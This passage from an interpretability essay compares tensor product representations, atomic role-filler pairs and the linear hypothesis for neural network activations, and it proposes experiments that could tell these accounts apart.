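Zhang and McCoy hold that TPRs include the linear hypothesis and add structure to it. This is true in a simple sense, because if all elements have the same role, and its vector is the single number 1, the TPR is the sum of the filler vectors. TPRs also include the view that filler-role pairs are atomic features, which is the case when the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too. But a hypothesis that covers both extremes rules out very little. It becomes a substantial claim about networks only if we limit the vectors' dimensions or use it to predict filler-role pairs that were not used to fit it.

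Lee and colleagues suggest that directions may be projections of a richer structure. This is a weaker position, because the structure need not be multiplicative. For example, they describe a small transformer that learned to multiply numbers. Linear directions identify each digit in its activations, but they are not enough to show that the clusters for the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, which reflects whether a digit is even and its remainder after division by 5. If the prism is exact, this structure is additive, because the two pentagons differ by a constant shift and each digit's vector is the sum of a parity part and a remainder part.

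The third view is that the linear account suffices. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) supports this view by constructing a transformer, with weights chosen by hand, that predicts which words can come next in a language whose grammar has a fixed depth of nesting. The transformer represents the symbols at each level of the syntactic tree, such as noun phrases, as vectors in a low-dimensional subspace. Its number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the tree, and its number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes and the square of the number of grammatical rules. It does not need Smolensky's nested products, whose size doubles with every level.

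This proves that such a network can exist, but not that training finds it. The construction also uses binding. Its attention heads select tokens by position, and each layer concatenates the heads' outputs before applying a matrix. If different heads fetch different children of a phrase, the result is a slot code, which has an interaction term.

The better argument for the linear account is practical. Detecting that the user, rather than the model, is deceiving requires only a direction for the pair of user and deception, without its separate factors. The factors become useful when there are no examples of a pair to learn from, as the last two columns of the table of counts suggest.

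### Observations that would separate them

Accurate probes, successful steering and additive analogies are all compatible with atomic pairs, so collecting more of them won't settle the question. It would be more informative to measure how a word's vector changes when the word moves from subject to object:

δ(f) = v(f, object) − v(f, subject)

Here v(f, r) is the pair's contribution to the activation, which we could estimate by averaging over many sentences. The parts claim implies that δ is the same for every word. If pairs are atomic, one word's δ doesn't help predict another's. If a TPR has filler vectors with few entries, δ varies between words but is a linear function of the filler vector. A researcher could therefore fit a predictor of δ from words' subject vectors on half of the vocabulary and test it on the other half. Accurate predictions would be evidence against atomic pairs, and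 predictions better than a constant δ would be evidence against the parts claim. The withheld-pair test already provides evidence of this kind, and most of the networks that McCoy and colleagues examined passed it.

Another test is how well a network encodes rare pairs of words and roles. A network that learns each pair separately should encode a rare pair badly even if the word and the role are both common, whereas the pair's frequency should have much less effect in a network with shared factors. The survey describes a related result by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found that linear maps from subjects to objects tend to emerge for facts whose subject and object often occur together in the training data. But a model has to memorise such facts one by one, so grammatical roles may behave differently.

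A stricter experiment would withhold pairs from the network's own training. Kim and Linzen (2020), cited by McCoy and colleagues, trained networks on data in which words like "hedgehog" appeared only as subjects. The networks then often made errors when those words appeared as objects. This suggests that sharing can fail for new pairs, but we can't tell from the errors alone whether the encoding was wrong or the decoder failed to read it. Comparing the network's vector for hedgehog-as-object with the product that a fitted TPR predicts would distinguish the two.

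TPRs and atomic pairs both describe an activation as a sum over pairs. It would count against both if editing the part of the full stop's vector that Zhang and McCoy's formula doesn't capture systematically changed a model's answers, because the model would then be using combinations of pairs that neither account includes.
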